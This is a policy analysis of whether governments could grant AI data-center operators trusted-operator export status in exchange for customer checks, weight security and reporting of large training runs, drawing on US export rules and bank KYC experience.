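# Could trusted-operator status for compute providers be tied to model safety obligations?

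## What trusted-operator status is and why compute providers might hold it

Trusted-operator status is an official approval that gives a vetted company a faster route through regulation as long as it meets set conditions. This may mean one approval in place of many licences, fewer inspections, or easier access to public contracts. Governments already run such schemes for importers, air cargo shippers and sellers of cloud services. The question here is whether a government could offer this status to companies that run AI data centers in return for checking who their customers are, protecting the AI models on their machines from theft, and reporting dangerous training runs.

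The question arises because training a leading AI model takes an enormous amount of computing power, few companies own that much, and those few want things that governments control. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, write in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* that only around a dozen companies own data centers that could support training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), even with the work spread over several sites. As for what these companies want, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) counted permits, regulation and electricity supply among the limits on how fast data centers could grow.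 In some countries, though not in most of America's close allies, operators also need American export licenses for the best chips.

### Providers, clusters and training runs

A compute provider, also called a cloud operator in this report, is a company that owns or runs data centers and rents out their computing power. A data center contains many computers, most of which hold several specialized AI chips. A cluster is a group of these computers that can work together on one job.

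A training run, the computation that produces an AI model, is one such job. The software makes predictions about a huge body of data, compares them with the right answers, and adjusts a very long list of numbers to make the next predictions slightly better. The final numbers are the model's weights. Almost all the money spent on the run goes toward producing them, and anyone who copies them has the model, so governments as well as the companies that paid for the weights worry about theft.

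Engineers measure the size of a training run in operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Regulators have often set their threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which his successor revoked, required reports on runs above that size. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a customer would need around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days to reach it. That was close to the most anyone had at the time. Patel and colleagues put the leading training clusters of September 2024 at 100,000 chips. The largest site on Epoch AI's list in late May 2026, Meta's Prometheus, had the computing power of about 760,000 H100s and, at the same rate of use, could finish the 90-day job in about a week. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> therefore now covers many more runs than its drafters had in mind, but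 the sites that can do the work quickly still belong to very few owners.

Some companies train models on scattered machines connected over the internet instead of in big data centers. Epoch AI estimates that the largest of these efforts used about a thousandth of the computing power that frontier models used. If that gap closed, developers could avoid the big data centers, and much of the case for working through compute providers would disappear.

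### The bargain

Any trusted-operator status is a bargain between a government and a company, and it runs in roughly this order:

1. The company applies, and describes its ownership, its sites and its way of working.
2. The government, or an assessor it has approved, vets the application. It may visit the sites.
3. The company gets the benefit, such as permission to receive chips without a licence for each shipment.
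4. In return it accepts continuing conditions. For a compute provider these could include the duties on customers, weights and training runs.
5. Someone checks that the company keeps to them, through audits, inspections or the company's own reports.
6. If it does not, the government suspends or withdraws the status, and the company goes back to the slow lane.

The Data Center Validated End User program, a US export status for approved foreign data centers, follows this outline. The customs program CTPAT, the known-shipper program for air cargo, and FedRAMP, which certifies clouds for US agencies, also follow it. The programs differ a good deal in how strictly they apply the last two steps.

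Trusted-operator status is weaker than an operating licence, because a company that loses the status can keep operating, though more slowly and at greater expense, while one that loses its licence has to stop. Tying the status to safety obligations therefore depends on how much the faster treatment is worth, and the arrangement has to meet two conditions.

A company will apply for trusted-operator status only if the faster treatment it brings is worth more than the cost of meeting its requirements. If no company applies, the government gains nothing.

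The second concerns behavior afterwards. A company that has joined complies with a duty if

$$p \times (V + F) > c$$

Here *c* is what the company saves by breaching the duty, for example by hiring fewer staff or keeping a doubtful customer. *V* is the value of the status it would lose, *F* is the fine it would pay, and *p* is the chance that the government detects and punishes the breach. Because the loss is uncertain, the company multiplies it by *p* before comparing it with the saving. This assumes that the company cares only about money and is risk-neutral. Real companies also have reputations and employees with consciences, so some will comply even when a breach would save them more than they expect to lose.

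The formula is crude, but it shows more clearly than a description of the six steps how much depends on enforcement. Because *p* multiplies everything else, a valuable status and a heavy fine have no effect if nobody checks for breaches. *p* covers punishment as well as detection. An agency might find a breach but hesitate to act because government departments depend on the provider's cloud, and a provider that expects this will behave much as if nobody were checking.

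*V* counts only benefits still to come. Egan and Heim (2023) observed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that an exporting country cannot take its chips back or control their use once they have left. A provider that has already received every chip it wants therefore has little to lose if it loses the right to receive more. *V* stays high if the benefit arrives shipment by shipment or year by year. A government can also lower *V* by accident if it speeds up the ordinary route for everyone.

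The comparison must hold for each duty separately, because *p* and *c* vary between duties even though the same status is at stake. An inspector can open a customer file and see that the proof of identity is missing, but to catch an unreported training run, the inspector must first learn that the run took place. A status could therefore be valuable enough to secure customer checks but not nearly valuable enough to secure honest reporting.

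The two conditions are also in tension. Each new duty raises the cost of compliance and deters some honest applicants. A company that plans to skip the duty doesn't expect to bear that cost, so it finds the status more attractive than an honest competitor does. On its own, the joining condition therefore favors companies that don't plan to comply. Vetting exists partly to correct for this, but it works only if a past record or an inspection reveals which companies those are.

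### Where the idea comes from

The proposal to regulate AI through compute providers arose partly from a gap in American export controls. From October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and American cloud operators did not have to find out who was renting. Egan and Heim proposed adopting know-your-customer (KYC) checks from banking, in which a business verifies its clients' identities before serving them. They argued against a blanket ban on Chinese access. A provider can measure how much computing power a customer uses and cut it off at any moment, which makes rented access easier to control than exported hardware.

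Heim and colleagues expanded this into a general account of compute providers as regulatory intermediaries, private companies that stand between a government and the companies it wants to regulate. They gave providers four roles.

Providers act as securers by guarding the building, the machines and the network, which helps protect model weights from theft. They cannot do this alone, because a developer with careless staff can lose its weights even from a well-guarded data center. Providers also act as record keepers, holding information on who used how much computing power and when. They already collect much of this information for billing. After an accident, it could help investigators find out who built the model.

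Verifying takes more effort. The provider establishes who the customer is and compares its stated activity with its observed use of the machines. For example, a developer might declare that it is training several small models, none large enough to report. The provider would check whether the pattern of use fits that claim and pass the case to the regulator if it did not. This check is much harder when a customer sets out to disguise a run. Finally, providers act as enforcers by limiting or refusing access. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could withhold a large cluster until the developer proves that it has told the government about the planned run.

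The three duties discussed here map onto these roles fairly well. Protecting weights falls under securing, and customer checks combine record keeping with verification. Reporting a dangerous run also depends on verification, but Heim and colleagues treat reporting as separate from the four roles. They think that in many cases the provider should keep its records and hand them over only when the law requires it, but that it should report unprompted in cases such as very large training runs.

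Heim and colleagues argue for involving compute providers, rather than only questioning developers, because developers' accounts of themselves may be unreliable and their incentives to misreport are growing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the American, European and British approaches all still rely on compute figures that companies report about themselves. Providers' records give regulators a second source to check those figures against. Working through providers also saves regulators effort, because one provider serves several developers and its usage data distinguish the few very large customers from the rest. Banks, which far outnumber the providers that can support frontier AI, already play a similar role in preventing money laundering, and airlines check passengers' identities and refuse boarding when the rules require it.

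The argument is weak on whether providers would do the job well. *Governing Through the Cloud* reasons from what providers are technically able to do, and describes its proposal as a conceptual model rather than a finished policy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that Executive Order 14110 assumed cloud operators would be reliable intermediaries, an assumption nobody had verified.

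Another objection concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports an argument that capable open-weight models make control through compute providers partly obsolete, since people can run them in too many places. That seems right about the use of models that are already public. The argument is weaker against a duty to report training, because open-weight models also have to be trained, and a large training run still needs a large cluster.

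Most of this literature is about obligations, with little on rewards. Heim and colleagues suggest in passing that a provider's operating licence or access to the newest chips could depend on its compliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes getting companies to join a regulatory scheme by making access to the latest chips conditional on taking part. Trusted-operator status is a milder version of the same idea. Heim and colleagues expected that the US government would probably need new legislation to make providers oversee domestic developers. Trusted-operator status has a practical advantage here, because a company that applies for a benefit accepts the conditions itself, provided the agency has the legal power to attach them.

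### Three kinds of provider

An intermediary is useful because it is independent of the company it monitors. Compute providers often lack this independence, and how much they have affects both *p* and *c*.

Some providers rent computing power to developers in which they have no stake. The banking comparison assumes this arrangement, and demand for it is large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Even a provider with no shares in its customer risks losing the rent if it reports the customer or cuts it off, and that income belongs in *c*. The sums can be very large. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that between May and October 2026 Anthropic signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of computing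 power from SpaceX through 2029.

Other providers have invested in the developers they serve. Amazon does not disclose its share of Anthropic, but Fortune (2026) cites estimates of a mid-to-high-teens percentage stake and reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on it in the first quarter of 2026. Google and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic, and they supply it, compete with it and buy its products. For an investor, *c* includes a share of whatever the developer gains from the breach, such as an earlier release. Heim and colleagues saw "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such partnerships and wanted more outside scrutiny, perhaps including a whistleblower scheme.

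Some developers own their data centers. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, for example, are part of companies with vast numbers of chips. Heim and colleagues count these companies as compute providers too, so that a developer cannot escape the rules by calling its computing internal. But the government learns nothing from a customer check when the company is its own customer, and a report on a training run becomes self-reporting again, which the intermediary was supposed to improve on. No separate company has records to compare with the developer's, so *p* falls unless the government sends its own inspectors.

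The closer a compute provider's ties to a model's developer, the more reason it has to protect the model's weights and the less reason it has to report on the training run that produced them. A provider that only rents out machines loses little directly if a thief copies a customer's model, though its reputation would suffer. A provider that has invested in the developer loses part of the value of its stake, and one that owns the model loses its own product.

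The kinds also overlap within a single company. SpaceX trains its own models and rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Google has its own frontier lab and has invested in another that rents from it. Anthropic is moving towards its own data centers under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct. Forlini writes that outside partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings, while Anthropic leases the computing power inside. It is not obvious whether Anthropic or the partner running the building would apply for trusted-operator status.

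## The export licence fast lane for AI data centers

The closest example of this bargain is an American export status for foreign data centers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, created the status in October 2024. It required operators to check their customers, have security plans and report regularly on how they used their computing power. In January 2025 BIS added limits on where operators could put their chips and whose models they could train. Four months later, under a new president, BIS announced that it would not enforce these additions, and it repealed them in November 2026.

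### The Validated End User program in China and India

American exporters normally have to apply for a licence before they ship controlled goods to China, which takes time and may end in a refusal. In 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced an alternative, the Validated End User (VEU) program. BIS vets a buyer once, and exporters may then ship approved goods to the buyer's approved addresses without applying for a licence each time. The program covered buyers in China, who had to put the goods to civil use, and buyers in India, who could also use them for military purposes.

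The value of the status varied greatly among holders, as the list BIS printed in the Federal Register (2024) shows. A Boeing composites plant in Tianjin could receive machine tools only if their accuracy was no better than 13 microns. Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an could receive any item covered by American export rules that it needed to make its chips, except extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment and the parts and technology for it. SK hynix, another Korean chipmaker, had a similar arrangement for its plant in Wuxi. After seventeen years, the list had eleven holders, ten in China and one in India.

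Several of them have since lost the status. In December 2024 BIS removed three Chinese companies: the toolmaker Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment and the chipmakers CSMC Technologies and Shanghai Huahong Grace. In August 2025 it announced that Samsung's and SK hynix's plants would lose theirs at the end of the year. BIS called the arrangement a loophole that spared a few foreign companies the licences their competitors needed, but it didn't publicly accuse either company of breaking the terms. It then gave both companies approvals for 2026, which they have to renew each year.

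The Korean case matters for the compliance formula given earlier, *p* × (*V* + *F*) > *c*, because it shows that a company can lose *V*, the value of the status, however well it behaves. Suppose the status is worth *b* a year, the company discounts future income at a rate *d*, and there is a chance *r* each year that the government ends the program for reasons unrelated to the company's conduct. If none of these change over time, then approximately

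$$V = \frac{b}{d + r}$$

At a discount rate of 10% and with no political risk, trusted-operator status is worth ten years of benefit. A 30% yearly chance of cancellation reduces that to two and a half years. The company then has only a quarter as much to lose by cheating, even if inspectors are just as likely to catch it. These numbers are illustrative, but a 30% risk doesn't look too high given what happened to the data center program.

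With annual approvals, BIS can regularly review how the company has behaved, and the company always risks losing the next year's approval. But a chipmaker planning a plant that will run for ten years can't count on the benefit for more than twelve months, and may be unwilling to spend much to qualify for it.

### Applying for data center status

BIS opened the program to data centers on October 2, 2024. Operators could apply for data centers in any country to which exports of advanced AI chips then needed a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among the eligible countries. An approved operator could receive chips and anything else on the US control list that its data center needed, with a few exclusions, mainly military items.

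In its application, the operator first had to describe its parent companies, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and its dealings with governments and armed forces. It had to declare any ties to organizations on American blacklists, such as the Entity List, whose members can receive controlled American goods only under licence. It also had to list its current and potential customers, unless a law or other exceptional circumstance prevented it.

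The operator had to provide much more information in the security section, including who could enter each building and who could log in to the machines, how it recorded and monitored activity, how it managed cloud customers' access, and how it would investigate an incident. A technology control plan had to state how much computing power each kind of use required. The operator also had to show how it would keep Chinese equipment and vendors out of its supply chain. Someone with authority to bind the company then signed a statement that it would comply with the program and accept on-site reviews by US officials.

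BIS expected about ten applications. Its paperwork notice included an estimate of 29.4 minutes per submission, but that is a standing figure for export applications in general and was almost certainly not meant for applications of this kind.

The End-User Review Committee, made up of officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, reviewed each application. The committee considered whether the operator had obeyed export controls, whether it could prevent misuse and diversion of computing power, and what relationships it had with American and foreign companies. The committee could also require a site visit before approval. A refusal created no new licence requirement, and the operator could still receive chips under ordinary licences.

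The committee also considered whether the host government had assured Washington that the technology would be used safely and securely, and it looked at that country's own export controls. An operator that wanted the status therefore needed its government to open talks with the Commerce and State Departments. This makes sense from Washington's point of view, since a local government could obstruct an inspection or seize the machines, but it also meant that a careful operator could fail to qualify because its government would not negotiate.

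### Conditions, reviews and reports

BIS sent successful applicants a letter listing the permitted goods and conditions that depended on the risks of the case. According to the Federal Register notice, the operator might, for example, have to adopt particular security measures, keep out people working for barred companies or countries, or refuse to supply those companies or countries with computing power above a set threshold.

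The last of these is the most interesting for the wider idea. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that since 2009 BIS had held that renting out computing power was not subject to its export rules. Chinese companies had therefore been free to rent the chips they could not buy. BIS could now make limits on such rentals a condition of the new status. The program thus gave BIS influence over behavior it did not otherwise regulate, which is much of the attraction of a voluntary status.

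Once approved, the operator could use the chips only at its own facilities in the authorized country. It could move them to another of its approved sites there, but needed separate permission to send them abroad. Before the first shipment, each supplier had to get a certificate from the operator about how the operator would use the goods.

Operators reported to BIS every January and July on the chips in stock, when they had arrived and who had received them. BIS could also ask how an operator was using its computing power, who its customers were and what each customer used it for. Officials could examine the underlying records on site. Operators also had to tell BIS promptly about any material change to the information in their applications.

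BIS could suspend or revoke the status in whole or in part, so the program formally included all six steps of the bargain. The notice provided for reviews "on a periodic basis" and visits "as necessary", but set no minimum number and did not specify who would pay for them. Operators wrote the twice-yearly reports themselves. An inspector can count chips fairly easily, but an operator's account of how its customers had used them is harder to verify, and that was the information most relevant to training runs.

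Another clause would complicate tying safety duties to this status. If the United States stopped requiring a licence for an item, or made it eligible for a general exception, the special conditions attached to that item lapsed. That is reasonable in export control, where the conditions exist to manage the risk of a particular sale. But a duty to report dangerous training runs would lapse too, even though the runs were no safer.

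It is unclear whether BIS ever approved a data center under these rules. All eleven holders on the list printed with the October 2024 notice belonged to the older program, and there is no known public announcement of a data center joining them. BIS had little time to approve any, since it rewrote the program three and a half months later. The application requirements are therefore good evidence of what four departments thought they could ask of a compute provider, but not of whether providers would have complied.

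### What the AI Diffusion Rule added

On January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world, with exceptions. Companies from the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could generally buy chips for sites in those countries without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain rules. Arms-embargoed countries and Macau stayed under strict controls. Buyers in all other countries faced limits on how many chips they could buy.

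The rule expressed these limits in total processing performance (TPP), the export rules' measure of a chip's computing power. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, well above the 4,800 at which the strictest chip controls begin. TPP adds up across chips, which makes it convenient for setting quotas. Most countries outside the allied group each got 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, to share among all their buyers without trusted status.

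Approved operators could obtain far more advanced chips than other buyers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes two kinds of data center status under the rule. Universal status let companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries build data centers almost anywhere under a single authorization. National status was open to companies from any country not under an arms embargo, and covered specified locations. According to the White House, a company with national status could obtain up to about 320,000 advanced chips over two years, more than six times what an ordinary country could import for all its other buyers.

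BIS stated the purpose of this gap openly, writing that the country allocations would encourage companies to meet the conditions for trusted status. In the formula, this raised *V* by making the ordinary route worse. Governments can make a fast lane attractive without giving its users anything new, but everyone who stays outside then has a reason to complain.

The conditions were in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations. A company with universal status had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the allied group and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States.

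An American cloud operator with computing power equal to a million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could put at most 250,000 in countries outside the allied group, and no more than 70,000 in any one of those countries, so it would need at least four of them to use its full 25%. Because the limits were percentages of the operator's total computing power, it could raise its limit in Malaysia by building more in Ohio.

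The supplement also required operators to get permission before training the most advanced models in many countries outside the allied group, or for customers based in those countries. The requirement applied to closed-weight models, those whose developers do not publish the weights, trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more. Even companies in allied countries that bought chips without trusted status had to certify that they would not rent a company from outside the group enough computing power to train such a model.

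Operators also had to account for their chips, submit to audits and accept that BIS could revoke their status. Separate paragraphs covered the storage of model weights and required the FedRAMP High security standard. Most of the rule's duties were to begin on May 15, 2025, but operators had until January 15, 2026 to comply with three of the supplement's paragraphs.

### Which conditions bore on model safety

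BIS wrote both versions of the status as export controls, and most of the conditions make sense only for that purpose. But some would have produced information or protection that a safety regulator would want.

| Condition | Use in export control | Use for model safety |
|---|---|---|
| Customer lists (2024) | Keep barred companies off the chips | Would identify customers able to train large models |
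| Security plans (2024) | Stop theft of chips and unauthorized use | Would also protect weights stored on site |
| Reports on how customers use computing power (2024) | Reveal diversion to barred users | Could reveal large training runs, but had no threshold for them and asked nothing about danger |
| Caps of 25%, 7% and 50% on location (2025) | Keep most computing power in the United States and allied countries | Very little |
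| Limits on training advanced models (2025) | Keep frontier development out of less trusted countries | Required permission for some very large runs, depending on place and customer |
| Chip accounting and audits (2025) | Detect smuggling | Would help a regulator estimate how large a hidden run could be |

The training limits come closest to a duty to report dangerous runs. They used a threshold based on the size of the run, required the operator to know what its customer was doing, and made it ask the government first. But they also depended on geography. An American developer training a model of any size in Texas had nothing to report under this status, while a smaller developer from outside the allied group could have needed permission for a much less capable model. Neither version of the status required a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities or to have a plan for handling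 any it found.

The January rule did have a safety argument behind it. BIS wrote that if the technology spread gradually, people could learn more about the dangers of each new generation of models and develop protections before the most advanced weights and largest clusters reached the rest of the world. Keeping frontier training in a few countries may allow time for this work, but the rule left the work itself to others.

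### The authors' case and industry's objections

BIS justified a worldwide licence requirement mainly by the risk of diversion. Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, so a list of forbidden destinations left gaps. A worldwide requirement would let officials examine any risky sale. BIS worried even more about model weights, because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. It had studied the problem for a year with the intelligence agencies and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State.

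BIS was willing to let some AI chips go abroad because it accepted that foreign companies would find uses that American ones missed, and that American developers might need large clusters overseas. It used trusted status to allow both. An operator could have a large cluster even in a country that BIS didn't fully trust, as long as it had agreed to security measures that officials could verify.

Industry objected strongly. Nvidia complained that the government had drafted a very long rule in secret and warned that it would damage American leadership in AI. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote in February 2025 that the rule put friendly countries such as Switzerland, Poland and India in a second tier, and that customers there would look for suppliers they could rely on, including Chinese ones. Gayed (2026), writing for investors in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*,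 objects on free-market grounds, calling the country limits rationing and the controls on model weights central planning. Some governments were unhappy too. Most EU members were outside the allied group, so the single market would have had two sets of rules for buying chips.

The warning about Chinese suppliers was weaker in the short run than it sounded. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS under President Trump, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and sell most of them in China, so a country that lost access to Nvidia's chips would have struggled to replace them in quantity. The warning was better founded over a longer period, because countries choosing a supplier for the next decade consider more than its current output.

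Smith objected mainly to the rule's limits on quantity and its second-tier label. He was much less troubled by the requirement that chips go to secure, trusted data centers, which large cloud companies could expect to meet more easily than their smaller rivals. The AI developer Anthropic supported the rule with changes, and wanted countries with strong data center security to be able to get more chips. The rule's unpopularity is therefore poor evidence that operators would refuse safety duties in exchange for faster licensing. It does suggest that a government will provoke opposition if it creates the reward by restricting everyone else.

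### From non-enforcement to repeal

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to begin complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. This caused much confusion because the rule had also restated some older requirements, and BIS had to clarify on May 31, 2026 that one of them was still in force. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China still needed a licence for advanced chips, even if they received them in another country.

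Meanwhile, the government attached similar conditions to individual licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, provided they met security and reporting requirements. In January 2026 BIS published terms for selling certain advanced chips to China, which the data center status had always excluded. According to the Federal Register (2026), the company receiving the chips had to run "rigorous Know Your Customer" procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access. The terms also capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount its maker sold for use in the United States.

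Administrations of both parties have made access to chips depend on checking customers, and the idea seems to have outlasted the rule that tried to standardize it. The conditions for trusted status were published in advance, so any eligible operator could try to meet them. An individual licence, however, goes to whoever negotiates it, and its terms usually stay confidential, so outsiders have little chance of finding out whether the holder has kept its promises.

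In July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates into a more favorable export group, which would normally have made a licence exception available to buyers throughout the country. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that BIS limited this exception to approved entities. BIS therefore still distinguished between companies in the same country, even as it improved the country's overall status.

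BIS had planned to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule formally by the end of the 2026 fiscal year, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls*, but the repeal took effect about seven weeks after that, on November 19, 2026. It was part of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also restricts renting computing power to Chinese companies. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely say this about their own regulations, and a company seeking a lasting arrangement with BIS might wonder who would decide the arrangement's future.

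The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement and the controls on exporting model weights. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) notes that BIS kept one of the 2025 licence exceptions, for chip manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of its controls on chips made abroad with American technology.

### Trust by headquarters

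The new rule created a different kind of fast lane. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. But the requirement does not apply if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. Gayed writes that the reports are monthly and that the first cycle began on December 1.

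An American company with mediocre customer checks can receive chips without a licence at its data center in the Malaysian state of Johor, but a Malaysian company next door with excellent checks cannot. The Malaysian company can't gain the exemption by improving its checks, although a good record might help its licence application. The American company won't lose the exemption if its checks get worse, unless it breaks some other rule.

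A status that depends on where a company is headquartered therefore adds nothing to *V* in the compliance formula. The exemption may be worth a great deal to the American company, but the company does not risk losing it by behaving badly. Pressure to behave well has to come from elsewhere, such as fines, the new limits on renting to Chinese companies, or BIS's general power to demand licences. The exemption may also encourage companies to rearrange their ownership, since moving a parent company's headquarters would bring a benefit that better security does not.

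There is a reasonable case for basing the 2026 exemption on where a company has its headquarters. Officials can check that quickly, whereas the 2024 status required four departments to study an operator's security plans and customers and a foreign government to give assurances. American companies also have people and assets within reach of American courts, so the threat of punishment is more credible. Headquarters was already a criterion in 2025, when universal status was open only to companies from the United States and some of its allies. Those companies also had to meet the conditions in Supplement No. 10, however, while the 2026 exemption requires little more than the exporter's reports.

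It is unclear whether the original 2024 data center status still exists. In its summary, BIS refers to rescinding the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule, and the 2024 status predates that rule, so it could have survived. Gayed reports, however, that BIS removed the data center framework from the section of the regulations that contained it. He mentions this together with the 2025 caps and doesn't distinguish the 2024 version from the 2025 one, so his account doesn't settle the question.

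The 2024 status was available wherever advanced chips needed a licence, except in arms-embargoed countries. If that text is back in force, the status is now available to operators in Malaysia and the other four countries. The Malaysian company in Johor could then show officials its customer list and security plans and ask them to approve it based on its conduct. If the text is not in force, the company will have to apply for ordinary licences while its American neighbor receives chips without them.

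## Know-your-customer checks by cloud operators

The Malaysian company in Johor and its American neighbor must both now find out who rents their chips, whether or not the Malaysian company can apply for trusted status. The rule that repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 also restricts chip exports to data centers that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, and an operator can't obey it without knowing its customers. Customer checks therefore have the most legal backing of the three duties. They also have the longest track record, because banks have done similar checks since the 1970s.

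### What a check involves

Suppose an unfamiliar company asks a cloud provider for 5,000 H100s for six months. Under the scheme that Egan and Heim proposed in 2023, the provider would first confirm that the company exists by collecting its legal form, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and directors' names. It would then identify the company's beneficial owners. Egan and Heim borrow their definition from American banking rules, which count anyone who owns at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it. Each beneficial owner would give a date of birth, nationality, home address and official ID number, which the provider would check against government registries.

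The provider would also screen the names against official lists, such as the Entity List and the Treasury's sanctions list. Software can do that in seconds, but the provider would have to use judgment about customers who aren't on any list. Egan and Heim suggest treating a customer as high-risk if, for example, the source of its money is unclear, its board has close ties to a country of concern, or it wants far more computing power than today's leading models need. For a large order, the provider would ask what the computing power is for and whether the customer plans to sublet any of it.

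The check continues after the customer signs up. If a customer said it would run a finished model for the public, but its machines appear to be training a new one, the provider should ask why. Egan and Heim want automatic warnings when a customer has used 50% and 80% of the compute threshold that triggers a full check, and they would cut off anyone who reaches the threshold without passing one. The provider keeps records of whom it served and whom it refused, and reports high-risk cases to the government.

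Most know-your-customer checks are easy for a provider that rents out thousands of chips at a time, because customers negotiate orders of that size with a sales team and have already given their bank much the same documents. The customer's stated purpose is harder to check. A provider usually can't see what its customers run, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which is meant to make it technically impossible for them to look. The provider does know how many chips a customer uses, for how many hours, and how the chips are connected. Those facts may suggest a training run, but they don't prove one.

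### What banks' experience suggests

American banks have to identify their customers, look harder at risky ones, and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the underlying law's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply across the industry. That sum is small for a large bank, so *F*, the penalty term in the compliance formula, had barely changed. Reporting rose because banks raised their estimate of *p*, the chance that they would be punished.

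Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split theirs across several days or accounts. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime in itself.

The checks are expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. It is hard to show that this spending achieves much. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of criminal money, though that figure leaves out the unknown number of criminals whom the checks deter. The checks can also fail on a large scale. In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $3 billion after launderers moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

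Better evidence comes from an experiment on firms that set up companies for clients. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as would-be clients and emailed thousands of these firms around the world, as they describe in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Nearly half of the replies did not ask for the identity documents that international standards call for. Firms in tax havens complied more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. A launderer who buys a company from a firm that skips these checks can then present a bank or a cloud provider with genuine papers.

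Egan and Heim hoped that a new US register of beneficial owners, due to start in January 2024, would make shell companies less useful. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners, so the register does little to help a provider find out who owns a customer incorporated in Delaware.

Compute providers have an easier job than banks in one respect, because they have few customers of the relevant size and can study each one. But banks have help from international bodies that have no equivalent for computing power. Some 166 national financial intelligence units share information through the Egmont Group, and another international body sets common standards and names countries that ignore them.

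### American rules before November 2026

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. The proposal carried out two executive orders: one that President Trump signed in January 2021 to address hackers who rent American servers, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which added reports on foreign customers who train powerful AI models. Providers would have recorded each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, contact details and IP addresses, identified its beneficial owners, and made sure that their foreign resellers did the same.

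Commerce could have exempted a provider from the customer check if the provider ran an approved program against abuse of its servers. The exemption was a small version of trusted-operator status, though skipping the customer check was an odd reward for being trusted. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Commerce appears never to have issued a final rule.

California nearly enacted its own customer checks in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. One clause covered operators of computing clusters capable of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed. When a customer rented enough computing power to train one of the very large models the bill covered, the operator would have had to establish who the customer was, how it was paying and whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would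 also have had to be able to shut down the customer's work promptly. Because the bill was meant for safety and applied to both domestic and foreign customers, it was closer to the duty discussed here than any export rule has been. Newsom's main objection was that the bill singled out models by size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. California's later law, SB 53, dropped the clause.

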